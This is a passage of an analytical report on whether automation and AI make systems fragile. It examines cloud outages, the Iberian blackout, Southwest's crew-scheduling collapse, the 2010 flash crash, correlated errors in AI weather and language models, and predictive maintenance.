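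The AWS outage fits the part about reliability systems well, because redundant Enactors started it and automatic failover prolonged it. Microsoft's redirected traffic fits too. Neither outage began with a failed manual repair, and manual repairs ended the one at AWS.

But the conjecture is hard to test. Much of a cloud provider's software exists to keep services running, and a large outage touches many parts of it, so a reliability system would probably appear in most reports even if such systems were no riskier than other software. A fair test would compare reliability systems' share of major incidents with their share of all the components or changes that could have caused one.

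Incident reports can make automation look worse than it is, because nobody writes one about an outage that automation prevented. Suppose a service has 20 faults a year that would each cause an outage. The company installs automation that stops 19 of them but turns one otherwise harmless fault a year into an outage. Someone who read that year's two incident reports would see one outage that automation caused and one that it failed to prevent. Automation would look useless, although it had cut the number of outages by 90%.

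As in the utility example, fewer outages can still mean more downtime. If the new outage lasts 14 and a half hours, as at AWS, yearly downtime rises from 10 hours to 15. But if an outage that long happens only once every five years, downtime averages about three and a half hours a year, and the automation is worth having.

Incident reports can show how long the bad outages lasted. Counting the outages that automation averted requires logs of its interventions and an estimate of how many of the faults it handled would otherwise have become outages. AWS could make that estimate for at least one system, because it disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide after the October outage until it could fix them. It could compare the faults that reached customers during that period with those in the months before.

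## Do grids, airlines and markets show the same pattern?

Three failures in other sectors can be compared with the cloud outages: the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, the collapse of Southwest Airlines' schedule in December 2022, and the "flash crash" in US financial markets in May 2010. In each case it matters whether automation had been absorbing smaller faults, whether it hid a worsening condition, and whether it made the final event larger.

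Modern AI caused none of them. The automation consisted of protective switches, a scheduling program and trading algorithms, all of types that existed long before today's AI models.

### How a grid controls its voltage

Spain's main power lines operate at about 400 kilovolts (kV). Excessive voltage can destroy equipment, so power plants have protective relays, automatic switches that disconnect the plant when the voltage passes a set limit.

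Voltage depends largely on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A long line that carries little current also supplies reactive power, which tends to raise the voltage.

Spain had several ways to absorb reactive power. Conventional plants, such as nuclear and gas, have automatic regulators that respond within a fraction of a second. Shunt reactors, which are large coils, also absorb it, but operators had to connect them by hand. Wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. If they absorb 0.2 megavars (the unit of reactive power) for every megawatt they generate, cutting their output by 500 megawatts removes 100 megavars of absorption, and the voltage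 rises.

### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, calls the blackout Europe's worst in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

Spain began the day with little voltage control in reserve. According to La Moncloa's *The Government of Spain presents the report* (2025), the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled ten conventional plants to help control voltage. One became unavailable the evening before, and Red Eléctrica did not replace it for the middle of the day. EPRI, a US power research institute, says the number of large generators running with voltage control was the lowest in recent years. Voltage was unstable from 9 a.m., though within legal limits.

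At 12:03 p.m. power on the Iberian grid began to swing back and forth about 0.6 times a second. The panel traced this to converters in one area of southern Spain. Converters are the electronics that connect equipment such as solar farms to the grid. At 12:19 a slower swing began across Europe. Spanish and French operators damped the swings by cutting Spain's exports and reconnecting lines. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that this raised voltages, because lower exports left lines more lightly loaded and the reconnected lines supplied reactive power. Operators had also disconnected some reactors when voltage dipped during the swings.

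| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces disconnect another 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | The Iberian grid starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
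| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

The plants near Granada had been absorbing 165 megavars, so when they disconnected, the voltage rose at neighboring plants. Those neighboring plants then reached their own limits and disconnected too.

*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) simulated this kind of cascade on standard test grids. On three of the grids, the event with the largest predicted cascade disconnected 11, 4 and 17 plants. With the protective relays removed, only 3, 1 and 1 plants reached the voltage at which they would have disconnected. Removing relays is no solution, because they protect expensive equipment, but the comparison shows how much of a cascade can come from automatic disconnections. With better automation, which adjusted the plants' reactive power to the voltage, only 2, 0 and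 1 plants disconnected.

Another automatic defense disconnected customers once the grid's frequency fell. The panel found that it worked as designed, but the design was for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage, so the defense could not stop this cascade.

### What the control room could see

Red Eléctrica could see the voltage on its main lines, and it had sensors that detect swings. pv magazine quotes the energy minister, Sara Aagesen, as saying that control centers had made calls about the instability that morning. But the operator could not see how close the plants were to disconnecting.

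When the transformer near Granada tripped, the main line there was at 417.9 kV, below the 420 kV limit used in Portugal and far below the 435 kV that Spain allowed at times. The relays often measure voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, where it can be higher relative to normal than on the line. If a plant sets its transformer so that 380 kV on the line gives the plant its normal voltage, and its relay trips at 110% of normal, the plant will disconnect when the line reaches 418 kV, only 4.5% above 400 kV.

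Red Eléctrica also did not monitor in real time whether conventional plants were absorbing as much reactive power as the rules required. It calculated this afterwards, for payments and monthly reports. That morning several plants met the requirement in fewer than 75% of the samples. Red Eléctrica could not see rooftop solar panels either, and some of them disconnected as the voltage rose. The investigators could not explain every disconnection. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's explanation that some plant owners had no fault recordings.

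This was closer to a gray failure, because parts of the system were near their limits while the operator's main measurements looked acceptable. Nobody was measuring most of the important quantities, or nobody looked at them until later. Unlike the leaking tank and the two autopilots, it was hardly a case of masking by automation. The nearest thing to masking came from the human operators, who stopped the swings but used up some of the voltage margin in doing so. EPRI concludes that they had treated the symptoms without resolving the cause.

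The official European scale for grid incidents also would not have registered a milder version of the blackout. According to a section of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), Spanish voltage was more than 10% too high for 16 seconds, but the scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. The swings before the blackout did not breach any of the scale's criteria either.

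About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and operators had too little time to connect the rest by hand before the collapse. The panel recommends switching reactors automatically and making renewable plants respond to voltage. On this evidence, Spain needed more automated voltage control.

Lack of practice was a problem during the recovery. Several attempts to restart regional grids from their own power plants failed, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbors. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, October 2026) reported the regulator's warning that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process.

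### Rules, investment and blame in Spain

Poor rules explain much of the blackout without reference to automation. Spain let its 400 kV network reach 435 kV at times, yet some plants only had to stay connected up to 435 kV, which left no margin. Portugal's limit was 420 kV, and no plant disconnected there until the Spanish cascade was well under way. The Portuguese grid differs in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Spanish rules also did not require renewable plants to respond to the voltage, and set no financial penalty for conventional plants that absorbed too little reactive power.

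Under-investment, in the sense of too little equipment, is a weaker explanation. The Spanish government found that the country had enough plants capable of controlling voltage but that too few were available that day, according to Strategic Energy. Investment in faster equipment would still have helped. Red Eléctrica recommended devices that control voltage continuously, according to the Energy Institute.

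The companies blame each other for the blackout. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that the utilities accuse Red Eléctrica of failing to correct a structural weakness that had already set off several alerts. If so, the warnings were visible and people failed to act on them. The utilities have an interest in saying this, since the regulator has opened cases against some of them as well as against Red Eléctrica. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported in December that the regulator had calculated the first fines and was preparing to send them to companies with minor violations.

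The panel's simulations provide unusually good evidence for the last step in the pattern, that the stress exceeded the remaining reserve. They showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, while more inertia (from heavy spinning machinery, which slows changes in frequency) would not have kept Spain's grid synchronized with the rest of Europe's. But no investigator found that years of successful automation had shrunk the reserve.

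### Southwest's lost crews

In December 2022 a severe winter storm led airlines across the United States to cancel thousands of flights. Southwest canceled 16,900 over 11 days and stranded more than two million passengers, according to ch-aviation. WPR reports that other airlines recovered relatively quickly.

Southwest used a program called SkySolver to reassign crews when flights changed. Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?* gives the airline executives' account of what happened. Southwest had canceled some flights in advance, as usual, but a storm was worse than expected and the airline had to cancel many more shortly before departure. SkySolver was good at changing future schedules but could not keep up with so many late changes. Once it fell behind, its records were missing changes that had already happened, so the airline could not properly assign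 crews to new flights.

A backlog like this can outlast the storm. Suppose an airline can process 300 crew changes an hour, normal operation produces 200, and a storm leaves a backlog of 1,000. If every new assignment works, the backlog clears in ten hours. But if half of the assignments fail because the records are out of date, the airline resolves only 150 an hour, and the backlog grows by 50 an hour even after the weather clears. This has the same form as a metastable failure. If the airline cuts its schedule to a third, new changes fall to about 67 an hour and the backlog clears in about 12 hours, even with half of the assignments still failing.

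Southwest did much the same. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Watterson, told employees that schedulers were trying to match crews and aircraft by hand, and that new disruptions kept undoing their work. The airline then flew only about a third of its schedule for several days to get its crews and planes back into position. The manual fallback failed because the job was too big and kept changing. There is no evidence that the schedulers had lost their skills, and well-practiced staff might have done no better.

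Automation does not seem to have hidden the weakness at Southwest. The airline's cancellation rate had risen from 0.8% in 2012 to 2.4% by 2022, according to the encyclopedia article *2022 Southwest Airlines scheduling crisis*, although the increase may partly reflect the December collapse. Pilots had picketed that summer for a better crew-scheduling system, and flight attendants' union members had complained about outdated technology for a decade. Managers could have known from these complaints that crew scheduling was a problem, but they may not have known how quickly it could get out of control.

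FOX 4's *Southwest Airlines reaches $140 million settlement for December 2022 flight-canceling meltdown* reports that Southwest pointed to the storm's record cold. The storm triggered the meltdown, but it can't explain why Southwest took so much longer than its competitors to recover. The program can't be the whole explanation either, because the executives said other US airlines used it too. The pilots' union blamed a failure to invest in newer software, while the Department of Transportation opened an inquiry into unrealistic scheduling. Both explanations could be right, because a schedule with little slack would leave fewer spare crews to absorb each cancellation.

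Huff reports that chief executive Bob Jordan said the airline's processes and technology "generally worked as designed". Watterson admitted that the software had a functional gap. Both statements can be true if the software was never designed to handle many late cancellations at once.

The official findings do not establish the cause. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025), which amends a 2023 settlement, concerns a $140 million penalty for violations of consumer protection law. Southwest accepted the settlement without agreeing with the findings. The best account of the software therefore comes from the company's own executives, who had reason to emphasize the storm.

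### An order that followed trading volume

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share indexes, already down more than 4% for the day, fell another 5–6% within minutes and then rebounded. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* is the official analysis by the US futures regulator, the CFTC, and the securities regulator, the SEC.

The regulators traced the fall to a large automated order to sell E-Minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, firms whose software trades within fractions of a second, absorbed the selling for about nine minutes. They then sold aggressively for three minutes, which added to trading volume and so made the algorithm sell faster.

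FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the original seller sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or 2,700 a minute. The algorithm's sales were set at 9% of market volume, which implies a volume of about 30,000 a minute. If traders pass contracts back and forth until volume doubles to 60,000, the algorithm sells 5,400 a minute, even though there are no new buyers. High-frequency traders did pass positions among themselves just before the pause. The algorithm used volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb, but the regulators later warned that high volume does not reliably indicate liquidity.

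By 2:45:28 p.m., standing buy orders for the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 had fallen to a quarter of their morning level. IFM, a financial education institute, says that E-Mini order books had shown far more sell orders than buy orders since 2:30. This information was available, but the selling algorithm did not use it.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover. The algorithm kept selling until 2:51, but there were now enough buyers for the price to rise anyway. In individual shares, however, a second loss of liquidity led to more than 20,000 trades across over 300 securities at prices more than 60% away from their values moments earlier.

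Investor fear may explain part of the crash, since the market was already falling and many investors besides the one behind the large order were selling. In those 13 minutes, some longer-term investors sold a net 80,000 E-Minis and others bought a net 50,000, so traders in between had to hold the remaining 30,000. But without the 35,000 from the single large order, buyers would have wanted slightly more than sellers were offering, assuming nobody else behaved differently. In 2015 US authorities also accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with large orders he meant to cancel, which the 2010 analysis had not mentioned. His orders would be an additional human cause, but they wouldn't rule out the feedback between volume and selling.

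### Comparing the three cases

| Case | Was automation absorbing smaller faults? | Did it hide a worsening condition? | Did it enlarge the event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iberian blackout | Partly. Plants' regulators corrected voltage, but operators switched reactors by hand | Little evidence. Nobody was monitoring the most important quantities | Yes. Each disconnection raised the voltage for other plants |
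| Southwest | Yes, for ordinary schedule changes, by the company's account | Little evidence. Staff had complained for years | Probably. Out-of-date records blocked new crew assignments |
| Flash crash | Yes. Trading software absorbed the selling for about nine minutes | For minutes. High volume looked like liquidity | Yes, although another automatic system stopped the fall in futures |

These events resemble the cloud outages. Automation enlarged at least two of the three, and probably all of them, but none shows that years of smooth operation had hidden a growing problem. We also can't tell from these events or the cloud outages how often automation enlarges a failure.

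A failure can result from automation together with rules, investment or weather. Spain's rules determined how its wind and solar plants responded to voltage, and Southwest's spending decisions determined what software it had when the storm came. An investigator could correctly call the Spanish blackout a failure of regulation and also find that automatic disconnections spread it.

These cases still provide some evidence about AI. The feedback arose because many automatic actions responded to a signal that those same actions were changing, such as voltage or trading volume, and it did not depend on how engineers had built the software. AI systems that responded to the same signals in the same way would create the same feedback, but these cases don't show whether they would do so more often. A learned model might detect that high volume no longer meant plenty of buyers, or it might miss this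 because its training data included no day like May 6.

Grids, airlines and markets also have different ways to stop such a feedback loop. An exchange can pause trading for five seconds, and an airline can cancel most of its flights for a few days. A national grid cannot pause, so it needs enough fast voltage control in place before the first plant disconnects.

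## Do learned forecasting and control models fail together in extreme events?

A learned model is least reliable in conditions unlike its training data, such as a record heat wave or a market event like the flash crash of May 6, 2010. An operator whose model fails can often get help from its neighbors, but not if their models underestimated the same event, because then they all run short at once and have nothing to spare.

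### Averaging forecasts that share errors

Operators often combine several forecasts because one model's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. How well this works depends on the correlation between the models' errors, *ρ*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

Suppose the errors of *n* forecasts all have variance *σ*², where *σ* is the typical size of an error, and every pair has correlation *ρ*. The variance of the average forecast's error is then

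(*nσ*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρσ*²) / *n*² = *σ*²(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

Adding models shrinks the second term but not the first, so the variance never falls below *ρσ*².

Suppose a grid operator averages ten demand forecasts, each with a typical error of 1,000 megawatts. If it assumes the errors are independent, it will expect the average to have a typical error of 316 megawatts. It then holds three times that, 949 megawatts, in reserve. The table assumes the errors follow a normal distribution centered on zero.

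| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average | Chance that the reserve is too small |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 316 MW | 0.13% |
| 0.1 | 436 MW | 1.5% |
| 0.3 | 608 MW | 5.9% |
| 0.6 | 800 MW | 12% |
| 1 | 1,000 MW | 17% |

If the correlation is really 0.6, the operator needs 2,400 megawatts to get the protection it thought it had. But it would soon notice the problem, because with one forecast a day, the reserve would fall short every eight or nine days instead of once in two years.

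A correlation between the models' errors is harder to detect if it appears only in extreme conditions. Suppose the operator measures a correlation of 0.1 on ordinary days and correctly holds 1,308 megawatts of reserve to allow for it. On an extreme day, the correlation rises to 0.9 and each model's typical error doubles. The reserve then has a 25% chance of being too small, and the operator could not have learned this from the records of ordinary days.

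### Why learned models can err in the same direction

Training data contain few extreme events, so a model can get them badly wrong and still have a good average score. Many AI weather models also learn from the same data, usually ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Any gap or bias in ERA5 can affect every model trained on it.

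The training objective can cause shared errors too. Many models are trained to minimize squared error, and the forecast that minimizes it is the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 70% chance that tomorrow will reach 35°C and a 30% chance that it will reach 43°C, that average is 37.4°C. Ten models that met this objective perfectly would all forecast 37.4°C, and all would be 5.6 degrees too low if the temperature reached 43°C. A forecast that gave both outcomes with their probabilities would have shown the risk of extreme heat.

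### Training without the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a model can learn about extreme storms from weaker ones. They retrained an AI weather model, FourCastNet, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 after removing every sample with a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above, which was 25% of the data. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another with 25% removed at random but all the strong storms kept. They trained each version five times from different random starting points, then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with 5,100 forecasts per version.

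A cyclone is stronger the lower its central pressure, and Category 5 storms in this test fell below 970 hectopascals. The two versions trained on strong storms followed the Category 5 storms fairly well but underestimated their strength. The version trained without strong storms forecast almost no pressures below 980 hectopascals. When started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Training the model five times did not fix the problem, because all five copies lacked strong storms in their training data.

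Ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the problem, because all the versions scored similarly on global weather, cyclone paths and weaker storms.

However, the model could apply some of what it learned in one region to another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic from the training data, the model still forecast that storms there would intensify. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, probably because they form through different physical processes. An event that is new to one region can therefore resemble events elsewhere in a global model's training data. The experiment tested only one model, and its training data lacked far more extremes than a working forecast service's would.

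### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with ECMWF's high-resolution physical model. It tests how well each model forecast values in 2018 and 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for their place and calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. There were far fewer independent events, because one heat wave can break records in many neighboring places.

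The AI models mostly did better than the physical model in ordinary weather, but they did worse on all three kinds of record at nearly all forecast ranges. They predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the previous record. They also tended to make errors on the same events, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because they share training data.

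Two studies from October 2026 challenge the broader conclusion that AI models cannot forecast beyond past records. The AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested forecast an average of possible outcomes, which smooths away extremes that the physical model can reach because it forecasts one possible outcome. Scoring only the days when records were broken also favors a model that predicts too many records. Zhang and colleagues recognized this second problem, but the physical model still did better when they chose cases by what the models had forecast.

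A fairer comparison uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent a range of possible outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested two AI ensembles on heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in ECMWF's physical ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's share to 9–16%, so much of the gap came from a bias that forecasters can fix. The AI ensembles still did better on measures that also count false alarms. But when the researchers used weather station readings, 50–52% of records were higher than every AI forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physical ensemble.

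*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) examines how far beyond past records AI ensembles' advantage extends. For heat two days ahead, four AI ensembles had error scores 18–34% lower than the physical ensemble's at the old record, and 55–62% lower at a threshold far beyond it. However, only 28 observations passed the higher threshold, and most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On those 28, Google's WeatherNext 2 did about 18% worse than the physical ensemble. The evidence for extreme cold is stronger, because all four AI ensembles did better than the physical ensemble on the records that occurred. Results for wind were mixed.

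The ranking also depends on which dataset researchers treat as the truth. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in another ECMWF dataset, but only 317,268 appeared in both. AI models tended to do best when tested against the dataset they were trained on.

Tropical cyclones provide the clearest sign that AI models inherited an error from shared data. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that one AI ensemble predicted storm locations better than the physical ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. Yet both AI ensembles tested on that year's storms underestimated peak winds by similar amounts, despite their quite different designs. Developers had first trained both on ERA5, which understates cyclone winds, and then adjusted them using data with stronger winds, but their wind speeds remained close to ERA5's.

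The 2026 studies greatly weaken the claim that AI models generally fail on record heat and cold. Their underestimation of cyclone winds is a narrower problem, but it matters to anyone deciding how many repair crews to have ready before a hurricane.

### Winter Storm Elliott

Several electricity companies underestimated demand during Winter Storm Elliott, the December 2022 storm that also overwhelmed Southwest's crew scheduling. According to ScottMadden, a consultancy, the forecast was about 10% too low at Duke Energy Carolinas and 8,000 megawatts too low at PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States. In Texas, ERCOT's *December 2022 Cold Weather Operations Public Report* (2023) describes weather forecasts that changed substantially from one run to the next in the days before the storm, which made the demand forecast change too. The weather forecasts were also wrong about when the cold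 front would arrive and how strong it would be. A utility with an excellent demand model can therefore still make the same errors as its neighbors if they all rely on similar weather forecasts.

Utilities also could not rely on one another. In Kentucky, LG&E/KU had to impose rolling blackouts, which the Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) attributes to generators that were unavailable or running below capacity, reduced imports, and the withdrawal of reserves that utilities in the region normally shared. Imports and shared reserves fell short because neighboring systems were losing generators while their own demand was rising.

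Winter Storm Elliott is good evidence that forecasts can go wrong together in extreme weather, but not that AI makes this more likely, because it is unclear how many of the demand models used machine learning. Forecast errors were also only part of the problem, since generators failed and better forecasts would not have repaired them.

Average percentage error, the usual measure of demand forecasts, can hide this risk. An expert named Silverstein told S&P Global that the measure is "wholly inappropriate" because the size of the misses is what matters. A model that is 1% off on 364 days and 10% off on the remaining day has an average error of 1.02%. It scores better than a model that is 1.5% off every day, even if the 10% error comes during a storm.

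To know whether neighbors will have power to spare, an operator needs to forecast how conditions in different places will vary together. *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) raises doubts about whether AI can do this. A model trained to forecast sea levels at eight stations on the US East Coast did well at each station, but its forecasts of how the stations were related were worse than random draws from past data. In a simplified model of the atmosphere, more training data did not solve the problem. But Wessel and colleagues found that AI ensembles captured the spatial pattern of temperature better than the physical ensemble did, so the weakness may not be general.

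### Grid controllers on unfamiliar grids

There is much less evidence on learned models that control systems than on those that forecast. Researchers train grid controllers mostly by reinforcement learning, in which software learns through trial and error in a simulation. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) found that reinforcement learning alone was not enough to run a simulated grid reliably, and that the controller also needed rules based on knowledge of power grids.

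*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a learned controller with a safety layer that can veto dangerous actions. After training on a small grid, the controller kept a much larger one running for all 200 steps of the test without retraining, with the busiest line at an average of 87% of its limit. A simpler version without the safety layer also kept the larger grid running for all 200 steps, so the test was probably too easy to show how much the safety layer helps outside the training range.

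*Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch* (2026) reports a similar test of grid battery controllers after changes to the grid's layout. Their average accuracy mostly held up, but how well they kept the grid within its limits depended on the controller's design and the new layout. An operator that checked only average accuracy could miss these differences.

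Both tests changed the grid's layout rather than exposing it to a record storm. They also don't show what happens when many separately owned controllers come from the same model. Suppose the owners of 100 batteries all discharge them at 6 p.m. because they use the same price forecast. If demand unexpectedly peaks at 8 p.m., all the batteries will be empty, whereas the same forecasting error in a single battery would hardly matter.

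### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

The AI agents that investigate cloud outages are language models, so shared errors matter if a company uses one model to check another's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

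The 33% baseline is too low for a fair comparison with human experts. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two people who misunderstood a question would also agree more than a third of the time. Even so, the overlap makes checking less effective. Suppose two agents each give a wrong diagnosis 10% of the time. If their errors are independent and they give the same diagnosis in a third of the cases where both are wrong, they will agree on a wrong diagnosis 0.33% of the time. If instead the second agent is wrong in half the cases where the first is, and they give the same diagnosis in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, this rises to 3%.

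*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured the forecasting errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models estimated the chance of "yes" on 568 questions about real events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, averaging the three would reduce error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts.

But this correlation doesn't necessarily come from a flaw in the models. If three forecasters all correctly give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors will be identical however it lands. The shared bias is more worrying, because all three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and unpredictable events alone are unlikely to explain that.

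Using several models still helps. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which combining models made joint failures less likely, but improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models failed independently. The choice of models mattered far more than the wording of the prompts. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is. A company that buys agents from three vendors should therefore test whether the agents make the same mistakes on its past incidents.

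### The quantitative funds of August 2007

Models with sound predictions can also cause a joint failure when too many people act on them at once. In the week of August 6, 2007, some hedge funds that used quantitative models to choose shares suffered unprecedented losses. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, proposed that one or more funds had rapidly sold a large portfolio, possibly because a lender demanded cash. In their account, the sale moved prices against other funds with similar holdings, which then came under pressure to sell as well.

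Borrowing makes this kind of loss spread quickly. Suppose a fund holds $80 million of shares, bought with $10 million of its own money and $70 million of borrowed money. If prices fall 5%, it loses $4 million, leaving it with $76 million of shares and $6 million of its own money. To get back to eight dollars of shares for each dollar of its own, it has to sell $28 million of shares. Those sales push prices down further for every fund that holds the same shares.

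Khandani and Lo (2011) identify two bursts of selling in August 2007, one lasting 45 minutes on August 1 and the other running from the market's opening until 1 p.m. on August 6. Starting on August 8, market makers temporarily withdrew money, which left the market less able to absorb sales. A simulated market-making strategy lost money that week but made money before and after.

Khandani and Lo inferred this from market data and simulated strategies, so who sold first, and why, remains conjecture. If they are right, a fund would have needed to know how many others held the same shares, and a more accurate model would not have protected it. The models were much simpler than today's AI, so this kind of failure does not depend on machine learning.

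### Do physical models and people share errors too?

Physical models share errors with one another, and so do human forecasters. Wessel and colleagues found that during the July 2022 heat wave, every forecast in ECMWF's physical ensemble predicted too low a temperature for London, even 12 hours ahead. Spiro compared errors across five topics and found that, before ChatGPT appeared, people's biases followed a pattern similar to the AI models', although five topics are too few to be sure. Replacing either with AI therefore doesn't turn independent errors into shared ones.

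It matters whether AI replaces the older methods or joins them. Suppose the grid operator with ten forecasts, whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, adds ten more of the same kind. The chance that its 949-megawatt reserve is too small falls only from 11.8% to 11.4%. If it instead uses five AI models and five physical models, with a correlation of 0.6 within each group but 0.2 between the groups, the chance falls to 7.6%. That is still far above the 0.13% it would be if all ten forecasts' errors were independent.

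Real forecasts show a similar benefit. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues, 2026) combined ECMWF's AI ensemble with a physical ensemble from the Met Office, Britain's weather service. For UK temperatures, the combination outperformed either ensemble alone at every forecast range. Combining the AI ensemble with ECMWF's physical ensemble worked less well because their errors were too similar. An AI model and a physical model from the same organization may therefore be less diverse than two physical models from different organizations.

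Developers could also make AI models more different from one another. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases, so an operator may be able to choose models with different errors without losing accuracy. Another option is to train models on artificial extremes. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of real hurricanes to create plausible storms that never happened. These storms could fill gaps in the training data, but if every developer used the same ones, any errors in the storms would affect all their models.

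The efficiency of AI models may discourage forecasting services from keeping a variety of models. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) reports that ECMWF's AI system produces forecasts ten times faster than its physical model and uses about a thousandth of the energy. In the paper's comparison, the physical ensemble was still clearly more accurate before statistical correction. If AI forecasts become more accurate on most days, a service could come to see its physical model as an idle backup. But most AI weather models still get their starting conditions from physical models, so a service that stopped maintaining its physical model could also make its AI forecasts worse.

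## Can AI monitoring and predictive maintenance reduce fragility?

Software that corrects faults can also record them, and AI can search far more records than engineers have time to read. If AI finds a worn part or a slow leak early enough for someone to fix it, automation makes the system less fragile as well as more reliable. This is the best argument against the idea that automation hides growing fragility. The most detailed evidence for this argument comes from Microsoft's cloud.

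### From sensor data to a repair

Predictive maintenance means repairing equipment when data suggest it is about to fail, instead of at fixed intervals or after it breaks. Sensors record signs of wear, such as vibration, heat or disk errors. A model trained on past failures uses these readings to estimate how likely the equipment is to fail within a certain time. The operator then weighs the cost of a repair against the expected cost of waiting.

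A planned repair that costs *R* and prevents a failure that would cost *F* is worthwhile when the probability of failure is above *R*/*F*. With a $10,000 repair and a $200,000 failure, that threshold is 5%. A lower threshold prevents more failures but causes more false alarms.

| Alarm setting | Failures prevented | Failures missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 0 | 20 | 0 | $4.00 million |
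| High threshold | 8 | 12 | 4 | $2.52 million |
| Medium threshold | 14 | 6 | 40 | $1.74 million |
| Low threshold | 18 | 2 | 180 | $2.38 million |

The medium threshold is cheapest if every failure costs $200,000. But if one failure in 1,000 also starts a disaster costing $800 million, the average failure costs $1 million. The low threshold is then cheapest, at $3.98 million compared with $6.54 million for the medium one. A company that has never had the disaster will probably leave it out of the calculation and repair too little. However, the low threshold takes 198 pumps out of service in a month, which uses up spare capacity.

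### Narya and failing machines

*Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao et al., 2020) describes Narya, a system that predicts failures of the physical machines that run Azure customers' virtual machines. Narya combines 51 expert-written rules with a model that learns from more than 100 kinds of measurement. The model predicts failures within the next seven days, because data recorded more than seven days before a failure looked much like data from healthy machines.

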